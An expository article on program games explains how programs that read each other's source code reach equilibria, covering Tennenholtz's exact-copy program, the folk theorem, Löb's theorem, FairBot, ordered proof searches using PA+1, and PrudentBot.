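# Choosing among equilibria in games between programs by ranking strategies and proving commitments

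## Games between programs and why they have many equilibria

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them. Each program receives the source code of the other programs as input and outputs its player's action. Researchers have studied such games since the 1980s because players who can inspect each other's decision procedures can sustain agreements that would otherwise collapse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists smart contracts, transparent institutions and AI agents among the things that program games could model.

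Because the programs can inspect each other, program games usually have many stable outcomes. Some are good for everybody, some are poor for everybody, and some are good for only one player. This makes it difficult for players who write their programs separately to arrive at the same outcome. One family of proposals gives each program a ranked list of outcomes or strategies and has it commit to the highest entry that it can prove the other program will join. These proposals rest on the game theory of programs and on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

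### Two example games

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each combination is an outcome. The players here act once, at the same time, and each cares only about its own payoff.

The first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell of the table holds player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
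|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and both players get 1 when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

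An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players do better under mutual cooperation. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which only one player defects, because any other outcome would make the lone defector worse off.

The second example is a coordination game, in which the players want to match but disagree about where.

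| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Player 1 plays X with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3. Each player then expects a payoff of 2/3 from either action, so neither has a reason to change. But they fail to match five times in nine, and 2/3 is less than either player would get from its less favoured match.

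In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is not itself an equilibrium. In the coordination game, the good outcomes are already equilibria, but there are two of them, so the players may not settle on the same one. Letting programs read each other makes mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also gives nearly every game multiple equilibria.

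### The exact-copy program

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the standard definition. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz allows only programs that are certain to halt, so that every combination of programs produces an action for each player.

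Programs that always cooperate or always defect add nothing to the original game. Tennenholtz's point is that a program is both a set of instructions and a file, and that one program can therefore compare another program's file with its own. For the Prisoner's Dilemma he considers this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 2 submits anything else, the texts differ, player 1's program defects, and player 2 gets at most 1. Neither player gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game played only once.

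McAfee published a version of the idea in 1984 and Howard published another in 1988, before it had its present name. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard wrote his in BASIC, while McAfee used the language of recursion theory. Both relied on quining, which lets a program refer to itself by reconstructing its own text, without an infinitely long listing. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

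That restriction is severe. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that one extra space in either text is enough to end cooperation. A harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", also ends it. Two people who agree on the aim but write their programs independently will therefore almost certainly defect against each other. They could agree on a text beforehand, but then much of the coordination happens outside the game.

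A list of acceptable partner programs helps a little, but whoever writes it must think of each partner in advance and check that it would cooperate in return. Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked the opponent's code for particular words, and he remembers that the winner contained those words but defected.

### The folk theorem

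Tennenholtz also showed how far text comparison applies beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. He proved a folk theorem, the usual name for a theorem that almost any reasonable payoffs can arise in equilibrium. The theorem relies on two concepts.

Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can produce them with some combination of mixed strategies, each player randomising independently. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least its threat point, the payoff to which the other players can hold it down when they do their worst and it responds as well as it can:

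vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over player i's strategies of uᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. In a game of two players this is also the amount that a player can guarantee itself by its own choice of mixed strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 for each player, because the worst that the other can do is defect. In the coordination game it is 2/3 for each.

Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. The proof constructs a single program for everyone to submit. The program stores a target strategy for each player and the strategies the others can use to punish that player. It compares the texts of the submitted programs. If some player's program differs, it plays its part in punishing that player. If all the texts match, it plays its part of the target. A lone deviator therefore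 gets at most its threat point, which is no more than it would have received from the target. Conversely, in a two-player game, no equilibrium gives a player less than its threat point, since the player could submit a program that ignores its input and plays a strategy that guarantees the threat point.

In the first example, suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Their expected payoffs are 1 − p + 2q and 1 − q + 2p. Both are at least 1 whenever neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other, and each such pair (p, q) is played in some program equilibrium. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of one player cooperating 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets 2.4 and the second 1.2. The second player accepts this because the first player's program would otherwise defect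 for certain. As Oesterheld puts it, "almost everything can happen", except that a player who always cooperates never faces one who always defects, because the cooperator would then get 0, which is below its threat point.

Requiring Pareto optimality does not single out one equilibrium either. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates with any probability of at least one half, the outcome is Pareto-optimal and can be reached in a program equilibrium. The payoffs of these outcomes range from (2.5, 1) through (2, 2) to (1, 2.5). If the programs cannot randomise, the only equilibrium outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and only mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal.

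In the coordination game, both matches are program equilibria because they were already equilibria of the original game. So are many inferior outcomes. If each player tosses its own fair coin, each expects 3/4, which is above 2/3, so some pair of programs sustains this outcome in equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues also study programs that read a common random sequence, which makes the set of equilibria larger still. Such programs could use one coin toss to choose between the two matches, giving each player an expected 1.5.

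Equilibrium thus rules out only the outcomes in which some player gets less than it could secure alone. A player cannot safely submit its half of whichever equilibrium it prefers, because the other player may submit half of a different one. Suppose that in the coordination game player 1 submits Tennenholtz's program with a match on X as its target, while player 2 submits the same program with a match on Y as its target. Because the texts differ, each program punishes the other player, and both get 2/3. The players still face a coordination problem, now over which program to write.

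### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling described how people often solve such problems without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two had no way to make arrangements. Any place and time would work if both chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Such an outcome is focal, meaning that players expect each other to expect it because something they all know makes it stand out.

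Mutual cooperation is a plausible focal outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma because it treats the players alike and gives them a higher payoff than any other outcome that does so. The coordination game has no comparable outcome. Swapping the two players and the names X and Y gives the same game with its two matching outcomes interchanged, so a rule that uses only the payoffs and treats the players alike cannot choose between them. The choice has to depend on something else, such as the alphabetical order of the actions, the numbering of the players or a custom both players know.

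When an outcome such as cooperation is focal, two players may both expect it and still have no reason to write programs with identical text, down to the spacing. To act on that shared expectation, a program needs a way to recognise what the other program will do, however it is written.

The obvious way for a program to respond to another is to run it and copy its answer. If both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes, unless they stop at a random depth, as the simulating programs of Cooper and colleagues do. A program can instead reason about the other without running it. Oesterheld gives a simple example, a program that searches for a proof of "if this program cooperates, the other one does too", cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Against an exact copy the proof is trivial, because both halves of the conditional are the same statement, and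 he argues that reformatting the copy makes the proof only slightly harder. A program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates is simpler to describe, but it is much less obvious that two such programs would cooperate with each other.

### Provability, PA and Löb's theorem

Such a program must search for proofs in a fixed theory, usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line.

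PA is about numbers, but it can also express statements about formulas and proofs, because Gödel numbering assigns a number to each one. Programs can be numbered in the same way. "This program outputs *cooperate* when it receives that program as input" and "PA has a proof of this formula" can therefore both be written as sentences of arithmetic.

Two symbols keep the levels apart. "PA ⊢ A" is a remark about PA, made from outside: PA proves A. "□A" is a formula inside PA, the arithmetical translation of the claim that a proof of A exists. *Löb's Lemma*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, dwells on this difference, and readers' questions beneath it suggest that it is where newcomers get lost. Three facts connect the levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists them as Löb's derivability conditions:

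1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Whatever PA proves, PA also proves to be provable.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half.
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A. The first condition holds inside PA as well.

The list does not include the principle □A → A, "if A is provable, then A is true". Anyone who trusts PA accepts every instance of this principle, but PA itself proves very few of them. For example, if ⊥ is a contradiction such as 1 = 0, then the instance □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. PA cannot prove this claim unless PA is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

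PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. This axiom matters when a program's behaviour depends on a proof search that fails. For example, PA easily proves that DefectBot, the program that defects against everyone, defects. But PA does not prove that there is no PA proof of DefectBot cooperating, because an inconsistent theory would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 does prove it, because if PA proved both that DefectBot defects and that it cooperates, PA would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. More generally, an inconsistent theory proves everything, so any claim of the form "PA does not prove A" implies that PA is consistent, and PA therefore proves no claim of that form.

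Löb's theorem describes exactly when PA does prove an instance of the tempting principle:

*If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.*

If PA can prove that a proof of A would make A true, then PA can prove A. Martin Löb found this theorem in answer to a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that it is true but unprovable. Henkin asked about a sentence B equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ B ↔ □B. This equivalence includes □B → B, so by Löb's theorem B is provable and true, although at first sight it seems just as coherent for B to be unprovable and false.

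The proof is short. It uses one further tool, the diagonal lemma, by which one can construct a sentence that refers to its own code number. Assume that PA ⊢ □A → A, and let L be a sentence with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). In words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". PA then proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by the first condition.
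3. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 2 by the second condition, used twice.
4. □L → □□L, which is the third condition.
5. □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → A, from line 5 and the assumption □A → A.
7. L, from line 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
8. □L, from line 7 by the first condition.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 6. *Löb's Lemma* presents the earlier steps as a separate result: for any sentence A, a proof of L yields a proof of A, whether or not PA can show that a proof of A would make A true. Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥: if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction.

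### FairBot against itself

Barasz and colleagues give the name FairBot to the following program for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

*Search for a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with this program. On finding one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

Like the exact-copy program, FairBot refers to itself, which quining makes possible. The definition is an idealisation, because no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. LaVictoire and colleagues imagine an oracle that can. Versions that limit the length of proofs behave the same way when the limit is high enough.

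FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection seems just as consistent, since both would defect if neither found a proof.

A short argument shows that two exact copies of FairBot cooperate. By the program's definition, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to "PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The first sentence is therefore equivalent to its own provability. Henkin asked about sentences of this kind, and they are provable.

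Identical copies could have managed with text comparison, however. The more useful proof in Barasz and colleagues treats the programs as two different implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A). This is what the two source codes amount to. If a proof of A exists, FairBot₂'s search finds it and FairBot₂ cooperates, and likewise with the roles reversed.
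2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of a joint statement yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. (A and B), from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves both A and B. FairBot₁ finds the proof of B and cooperates, and FairBot₂ finds the proof of A and cooperates. Mutual defection is ruled out, although it looked consistent, because it would require that no proof of cooperation exist, and line 5 supplies one.

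The argument needs only that each program cooperates when the relevant proof exists and that PA can verify this from the code, without comparing the programs' texts. Two FairBots written in different programming languages will therefore cooperate, and so will FairBots that search for proofs in different formal theories, as long as the theories share a strong enough common core. Barasz and colleagues give a rather extreme case, in which one FairBot searches PA+1 and the other searches PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The programs cooperate even though the two theories contradict each other.

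Later work has checked the result and shortened its proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with software that automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor. It also covers groups of more than two programs, and estimates that the proofs become roughly three times as efficient.

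A program that defects against FairBot gains nothing from FairBot's readiness to cooperate. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects, that statement is false, so PA does not prove it as long as PA is sound, meaning that its theorems are true. FairBot's search for a proof then fails, and it defects. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable, assuming only that PA is sound. Against DefectBot, it is enough to assume that PA is consistent, because PA proves that DefectBot defects.

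Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player who replaces its FairBot with a program that defects gets 1, not the lone defector's 3, and one who replaces it with a program that cooperates gets at most the 2 it already had. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot corrects this fault.

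FairBot removes the dependence on how programs are spelled, but there are still many equilibria, because nothing in the proof depends on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld remarks to Filan, the two actions are only labels. Exchanging them gives a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) examines this design with a limit on proof length and finds that, if the limit is high enough, two such programs each find a proof of mutual defection and so defect. The argument is the same as the one showing that two FairBots cooperate.

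In the coordination game, the same construction works for either match. Suppose each player submits a program that plays X if it finds a proof that the other program plays X, and otherwise randomises to hold the other player's expected payoff to at most 2/3. Both programs then play X, by the five lines above, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. This is a program equilibrium with payoffs (2, 1). Replacing X with Y throughout gives another, with payoffs (1, 2). Neither equilibrium depends on the exact text of the programs.

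## Searching for proofs in order of preference

Each of these programs looks for a proof of one outcome, which its author picked in advance. If there is no such proof, the program punishes the other player, even when the two could have settled on another outcome that suited both. An author can avoid this by giving the program an ordering, a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. The program tries to prove each outcome in turn and acts on the first proof it finds.

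### From matching to ranking

This kind of ordered proof search goes back to *AI cooperation in practice*, a July 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post posed a puzzle about two programs that can read their own and each other's source code. Each program searches for a proof that the two give the same output, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The puzzle formalized a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player cooperates if it expects the other to cooperate exactly when it does.

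Two such programs cooperate. Let S be the sentence "the two programs act alike". If PA proves S, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. PA can prove this from the source code, so PA ⊢ □S → S and, by Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The programs look for a proof of S instead of responding to S directly, and this difference matters. One reader recalled an objection to the simpler rule "cooperate exactly when both players act alike". Against DefectBot, which always defects, this rule has no consistent answer, because cooperating would make the players differ, so the rule would require defection, and defecting would make them alike, so the rule would require cooperation. Searching for a proof avoids this problem. Against DefectBot, acting alike means defecting, so the program defects unless PA proves that it defects. "This program defects" is therefore equivalent to its own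 unprovability, like Gödel's sentence. It is true but unprovable, so the program finds no proof and defects.

In the comments beneath the post, somebody, apparently Vladimir Nesov, developed the puzzle into a recipe for other games. The comment replaces S with "both programs cooperate", which has much the same effect. It then puts another search in front, for a proof that the program itself defects while its opponent cooperates. The purpose is to take advantage of opponents that would cooperate whatever happened. From there it is a short step to the general recipe:

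*List all pairs of actions, one action for each player, from best to worst for this program's player. For each pair in turn, search for a proof that both programs play their parts of it. On finding a proof, play this program's part. If every search fails, play a default action.*

The comment doesn't specify the default action. Each proof must cover the program's own action as well as its opponent's, whereas FairBot needs a proof only about its opponent.

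### How the order decides the result

The effect of the search order is easiest to see without an opponent. *AI cooperation in practice*, a wiki page by Cousin it with the proofs for the post of the same name, describes a program that looks for a proof that it outputs 1. If it finds one, it outputs 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it outputs 0.

The program outputs 1. Let O₁ be the sentence "this program outputs 1". The source code shows that if a proof of O₁ exists, the program finds it and outputs 1, so PA ⊢ □O₁ → O₁. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ O₁.

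The program outputs 1 because it goes through written proofs and checks them, rather than running itself. Checking each proof takes a finite number of steps, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one of them is a proof of O₁. If the program ran itself, it would output 0, as some readers expected, because to determine whether it will output 1 it would first have to determine the same thing again, and so on until it ran out of time.

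Another reader asked whether the same argument also proves that the program outputs 2. It does not, because the argument needs PA to prove □O₂ → O₂, where O₂ is "this program outputs 2". The argument works for 1 and not for 2 only because the program searches for a proof of O₁ first. A proof of O₂ makes the program output 2 only if that search has failed, so the code gives only (□O₂ and ¬□O₁) → O₂.

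### Two programs with the same list

The same thing happens when two programs share an ordering. Suppose both go through one list of joint outcomes, and the outcome at the top has player 1 playing a and player 2 playing b. Let T be the sentence "player 1's program plays a and player 2's program plays b". PA proves the following:

1. □T → player 1's program plays a. Its search for T comes before all others, so if a proof exists the program finds it and plays its part.
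2. □T → player 2's program plays b, for the same reason.
3. □T → T, from lines 1 and 2.
4. T, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Both programs find the proof of T and play the top outcome. They never reach the rest of the list.

These lines don't depend on the payoffs of a and b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs whose list starts with mutual cooperation each get 2, and two whose list starts with mutual defection each get 1. In the coordination game, a list that starts with player 1 on X and player 2 on Y makes the programs choose those mismatched actions, and both get 0. The list determines which outcome the proof enforces. One commenter on the post also distinguished enforcing an agreement from finding a fair one, and thought fairness was difficult enough to deserve separate study.

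A player may refuse to submit such a program. If the list starts with player 1 cooperating and player 2 defecting, player 1 gets 0 but could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so the pair of programs is not a program equilibrium.

The lower entries in the list matter because they determine what happens when one player submits a different program, although two programs with the same list never reach them. CC means that both programs cooperate, and CD means that player 1's program cooperates and player 2's defects. Suppose player 1's program searches for a proof of CC, then for a proof of CD, and otherwise defects. Against a copy of itself, it cooperates and gets 2. If player 2 submits DefectBot instead, a proof of CD would make player 1's program cooperate, because it cooperates whichever search succeeds first. DefectBot always defects, so PA ⊢ □CD → CD, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ CD.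 Player 1's program therefore cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, while player 2 gets 3. By listing an outcome worth less than its threat point, player 1 has given player 2 a reason to deviate. Player 1 can avoid this by ending the list before any such outcome and making the default action a punishment.

The entries can also be procedures instead of single actions, as in another comment under *AI cooperation in practice*. One program searches for a proof that its own output equals that of a procedure Foo and that the other program's output equals that of a procedure Bar. If it finds a proof, it runs Foo. The other program makes the same search and runs Bar. The four lines above apply unchanged, even if neither program can prove what Foo or Bar will output. In the coordination game, both procedures could compute some distant digit of π and play X if it is even and Y if it is odd. The programs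 would then play the same action, and whoever wrote the list would not need to know which one.

### Each program with its own list

The recipe in the comment does not give the programs a common list. Each ranks the outcomes by its own player's payoff, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the two rankings differ at the top. Player 1 would most like to defect while player 2 cooperates, an outcome written DC here. Player 2 would most like CD. Mutual cooperation comes next for both. Let the default action be defection. The programs then read:

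*Player 1: if PA proves DC, defect. Otherwise, if PA proves CC, cooperate. Otherwise defect.*

*Player 2: if PA proves CD, defect. Otherwise, if PA proves CC, cooperate. Otherwise defect.*

It would seem that neither program can prove its favourite outcome, since the other would have to cooperate with a defector, and that both then move on to CC and cooperate by Löb's theorem. In fact both defect. The reason lies in what the programs would do if PA were inconsistent:

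1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → (□DC and □CD). An inconsistent theory proves everything, including both players' favourite outcomes.
2. PA ⊢ □⊥ → both programs defect, from line 1 and the source code.
3. PA ⊢ CC → ¬□⊥, which is line 2 turned round. If both programs cooperate, PA is consistent.

If PA proved CC, then by line 3 it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to DC and CD, because each includes one program's cooperation and so also implies that PA is consistent. Every search therefore fails, both programs fall back on the default, and each player gets 1.

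Adding mutual defection to the lists doesn't change the outcome, since the programs then prove it and play it. Two programs with only CC on their lists would have got 2 each. Each player has therefore lost 1 by putting a more ambitious outcome first, even though neither program could have achieved that outcome.

Almost nobody expects PA to be inconsistent, but the possibility affects how the programs act because they act only on proofs. A PA proof that they cooperate would have to rule out the case in which PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot do, so they defect. To get a proof of CC from Löb's theorem, PA would have to prove □CC → CC. It does not, because a proof of CC leads player 1's program to cooperate only if its search for DC has failed, and PA never proves that a PA search fails.

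A reader commenting on the post noticed this difficulty and asked whether the extra search would leave the program without the premise that Löb's theorem needs. The original comment now opens with a warning that the scheme is "not obviously possible".

The same difficulty arises in other games, and even against opponents that don't search for proofs. In the coordination game, suppose player 2's program ignores its input and always plays Y. Player 1's best reply is then Y. With player 1's action written first, player 1's ordering is XX (payoff 2), YY (payoff 1), and then the mismatches XY and YX (payoff 0).

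PA refutes XX, since it proves that player 2 plays Y. But if PA were inconsistent, it would also prove XX, and player 1's program would play X. A proof of YY would therefore again be a proof that PA is consistent, and PA has no such proof. The program finds no proof of YY and moves on to the mismatch XY, where Löb's theorem does apply. Suppose PA proves XY. If it also proves XX, the program plays X at once. If it does not prove XX, then PA is consistent, so it cannot prove YY or the other mismatch, both of which contradict XY, and the program reaches XY and plays X. Either way, a proof of XY makes XY true, so PA proves XY. Player 1's program therefore plays X against an opponent that always plays Y, and gets 0.

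An ordering meant to secure the best available payoff thus leads the program to choose the wrong action against one of the simplest possible opponents.

### A stronger theory for later entries

Commenters on the post suggested two remedies. One keeps a single theory and gives later searches a higher limit on the length of proofs. The other lets later searches use a stronger theory. When the search for a favourite outcome fails, the program adds to PA an axiom stating that the search failed, then searches for the next outcome in the enlarged theory. This theory can prove that the program will reach the next outcome, which PA could not.

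In the Prisoner's Dilemma the enlarged theory turns out to be PA+1. Player 1's program then becomes:

*If PA proves DC, defect. Otherwise, if PA+1 proves CC, cooperate. Otherwise defect.*

Player 2's program is the same with CD in place of DC. Write □₁A for "PA+1 proves A". The argument that two such programs cooperate has two parts. The first shows that PA+1 proves that the searches for DC and CD fail:

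1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → both programs defect, as before.
2. PA ⊢ DC → ¬□⊥, since DC includes player 2's cooperation.
3. PA ⊢ □DC → □¬□⊥, from line 2 by the first two derivability conditions.
4. PA ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥. This is Gödel's second theorem, which PA can itself prove about PA.
5. PA ⊢ □DC → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. PA+1 ⊢ ¬□DC, from line 5 and the axiom that PA is consistent.

Exchanging the players gives PA+1 ⊢ ¬□CD. With both favourite outcomes out of the way, the usual argument applies to CC:

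7. PA+1 ⊢ □₁CC → CC. Both programs reach their search for CC, so if a proof exists both find it and cooperate.
8. PA+1 ⊢ CC, by Löb's theorem, which holds for PA+1 as it does for PA.

When the programs run, each searches PA for a proof of its top-ranked outcome and finds none, then searches PA+1 and finds a proof of CC. Both cooperate and get 2.

Line 5 also explains why the commenters' theory is the same as PA+1 in this game. If PA is consistent, the search for DC fails, and any failed search implies that PA is consistent, so adding either statement to PA gives the same theorems.

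Trusting PA+1 requires little more than trusting PA. Anyone who believes that PA's theorems are true already believes that PA is consistent, since a contradiction is not true. If PA's theorems are true, PA+1 is sound as well. The repaired program cooperates only when PA+1 proves that its opponent does too, so it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A player who faces the repaired program can therefore get at most 2, and two copies of it form a program equilibrium.

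The program also exploits CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, as its author intended when ranking the outcomes. When player 2 submits CooperateBot, a proof of DC makes player 1's program defect while CooperateBot still cooperates, so PA ⊢ □DC → DC. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves DC, so the program defects and gets 3, whereas FairBot would have got 2. This result does not depend on the repair, because DC is the program's top entry and no earlier search has to fail first.

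The repair also works in the coordination game. Against the opponent that always plays Y, PA+1 proves that the search for XX fails, because PA already refutes XX. A PA+1 proof of YY would then make player 1's program play Y, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The program therefore gets 1 instead of 0. Longer lists can require still stronger theories. To show that a search in PA+1 fails, a program needs at least PA+2, which is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent.

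### What the repair costs

The repaired program cooperates with its copies but not with FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, the repaired program would find a proof of DC and defect, so a PA proof that it cooperates would again prove PA consistent. FairBot therefore finds no such proof and defects. The repaired program then finds no proof of DC or CC, since both are false when FairBot defects. It defects by default, and each player gets 1.

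The problem extends beyond FairBot. The repaired program cooperates only after a search in PA has failed, so there is no opponent with which PA proves it cooperates. Every program that requires such a proof before cooperating will therefore defect against it. This includes the repaired program's simplest relative, which has only CC on its list and searches for a proof of CC in PA.

It might seem enough to let FairBot search PA+1 too. This also ends in mutual defection, for a slightly different reason. Let player 2 submit a FairBot that searches PA+1, and consider what would happen if PA+1 were inconsistent:

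1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → DC. If PA is inconsistent, the repaired program defects. PA+1 is then inconsistent too, so this FairBot finds a proof of anything and cooperates.
2. If PA+1 is inconsistent, then PA proves □⊥, because PA must refute the one axiom that PA+1 adds.
3. So if PA+1 is inconsistent, PA proves DC, from lines 1 and 2, and the repaired program defects.

PA can carry out this reasoning. If PA+1 proved that the repaired program cooperates, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. So FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, and the repaired program defects too. Two copies of the repaired program avoid this problem because both would defect if PA were inconsistent. DC would then be false, which is how PA+1 can rule out a proof of DC.

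Barasz and colleagues prove a general result about modal agents that explains the failure with the ordinary FairBot. Modal agents are idealised programs whose actions depend only on which statements about the players are provable. Some of them, including all the ordered searches described so far, use only statements about how the two players act against each other. If PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

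Suppose PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates whenever such a proof exists, and PA can prove that this one exists, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA likewise proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent. The agent's action depends only on what is provable about the two players' actions, which is the same for both opponents, so the agent must act the same way against both.

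An ordered search over the joint actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate with FairBot or defect against CooperateBot, but it cannot do both, whatever order it uses and whichever theory it uses for each entry. A program that does both has to examine something besides the present game.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced to improve on FairBot, looks at how its opponent would play against a third program:

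*If PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, cooperate. Otherwise defect.*

The test involving DefectBot detects opponents that cooperate unconditionally. CooperateBot fails it by cooperating with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot, because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate.

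FairBot meets PrudentBot's requirement that its opponent provably defect against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and therefore that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that this PA+1 proof exists, so PA can verify that FairBot meets the requirement. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. By definition, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. These two facts have the same form as those that make two FairBots cooperate, so the same five-line argument shows that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other.

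PrudentBot cooperates with its copies for the same reason, since PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot and the repaired ordered search both use PA and PA+1. The ordered search goes to PA+1 after a search in PA has failed, and its cooperation depends on that failure, whereas PrudentBot cooperates when two searches have succeeded. By the first derivability condition, PA can prove that a proof exists whenever there is one, but it can never prove that a proof does not exist. PA can therefore prove that PrudentBot cooperates with a suitable partner, and a partner such as FairBot can act on that proof.

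The table gives the payoff to each of four programs against four opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Its own copy | FairBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches PA for CC only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Own ordering, all searches in PA | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Own ordering, CC searched in PA+1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but its test needs the stronger theory. If PrudentBot searched in PA for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, neither FairBot nor a copy of PrudentBot would pass, because each would cooperate with DefectBot if PA were inconsistent. This version of PrudentBot would therefore defect against itself. Barasz and colleagues point out that a theory stronger than PA+1 would let more opponents pass the test without making PrudentBot exploitable, since PrudentBot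 would still require a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

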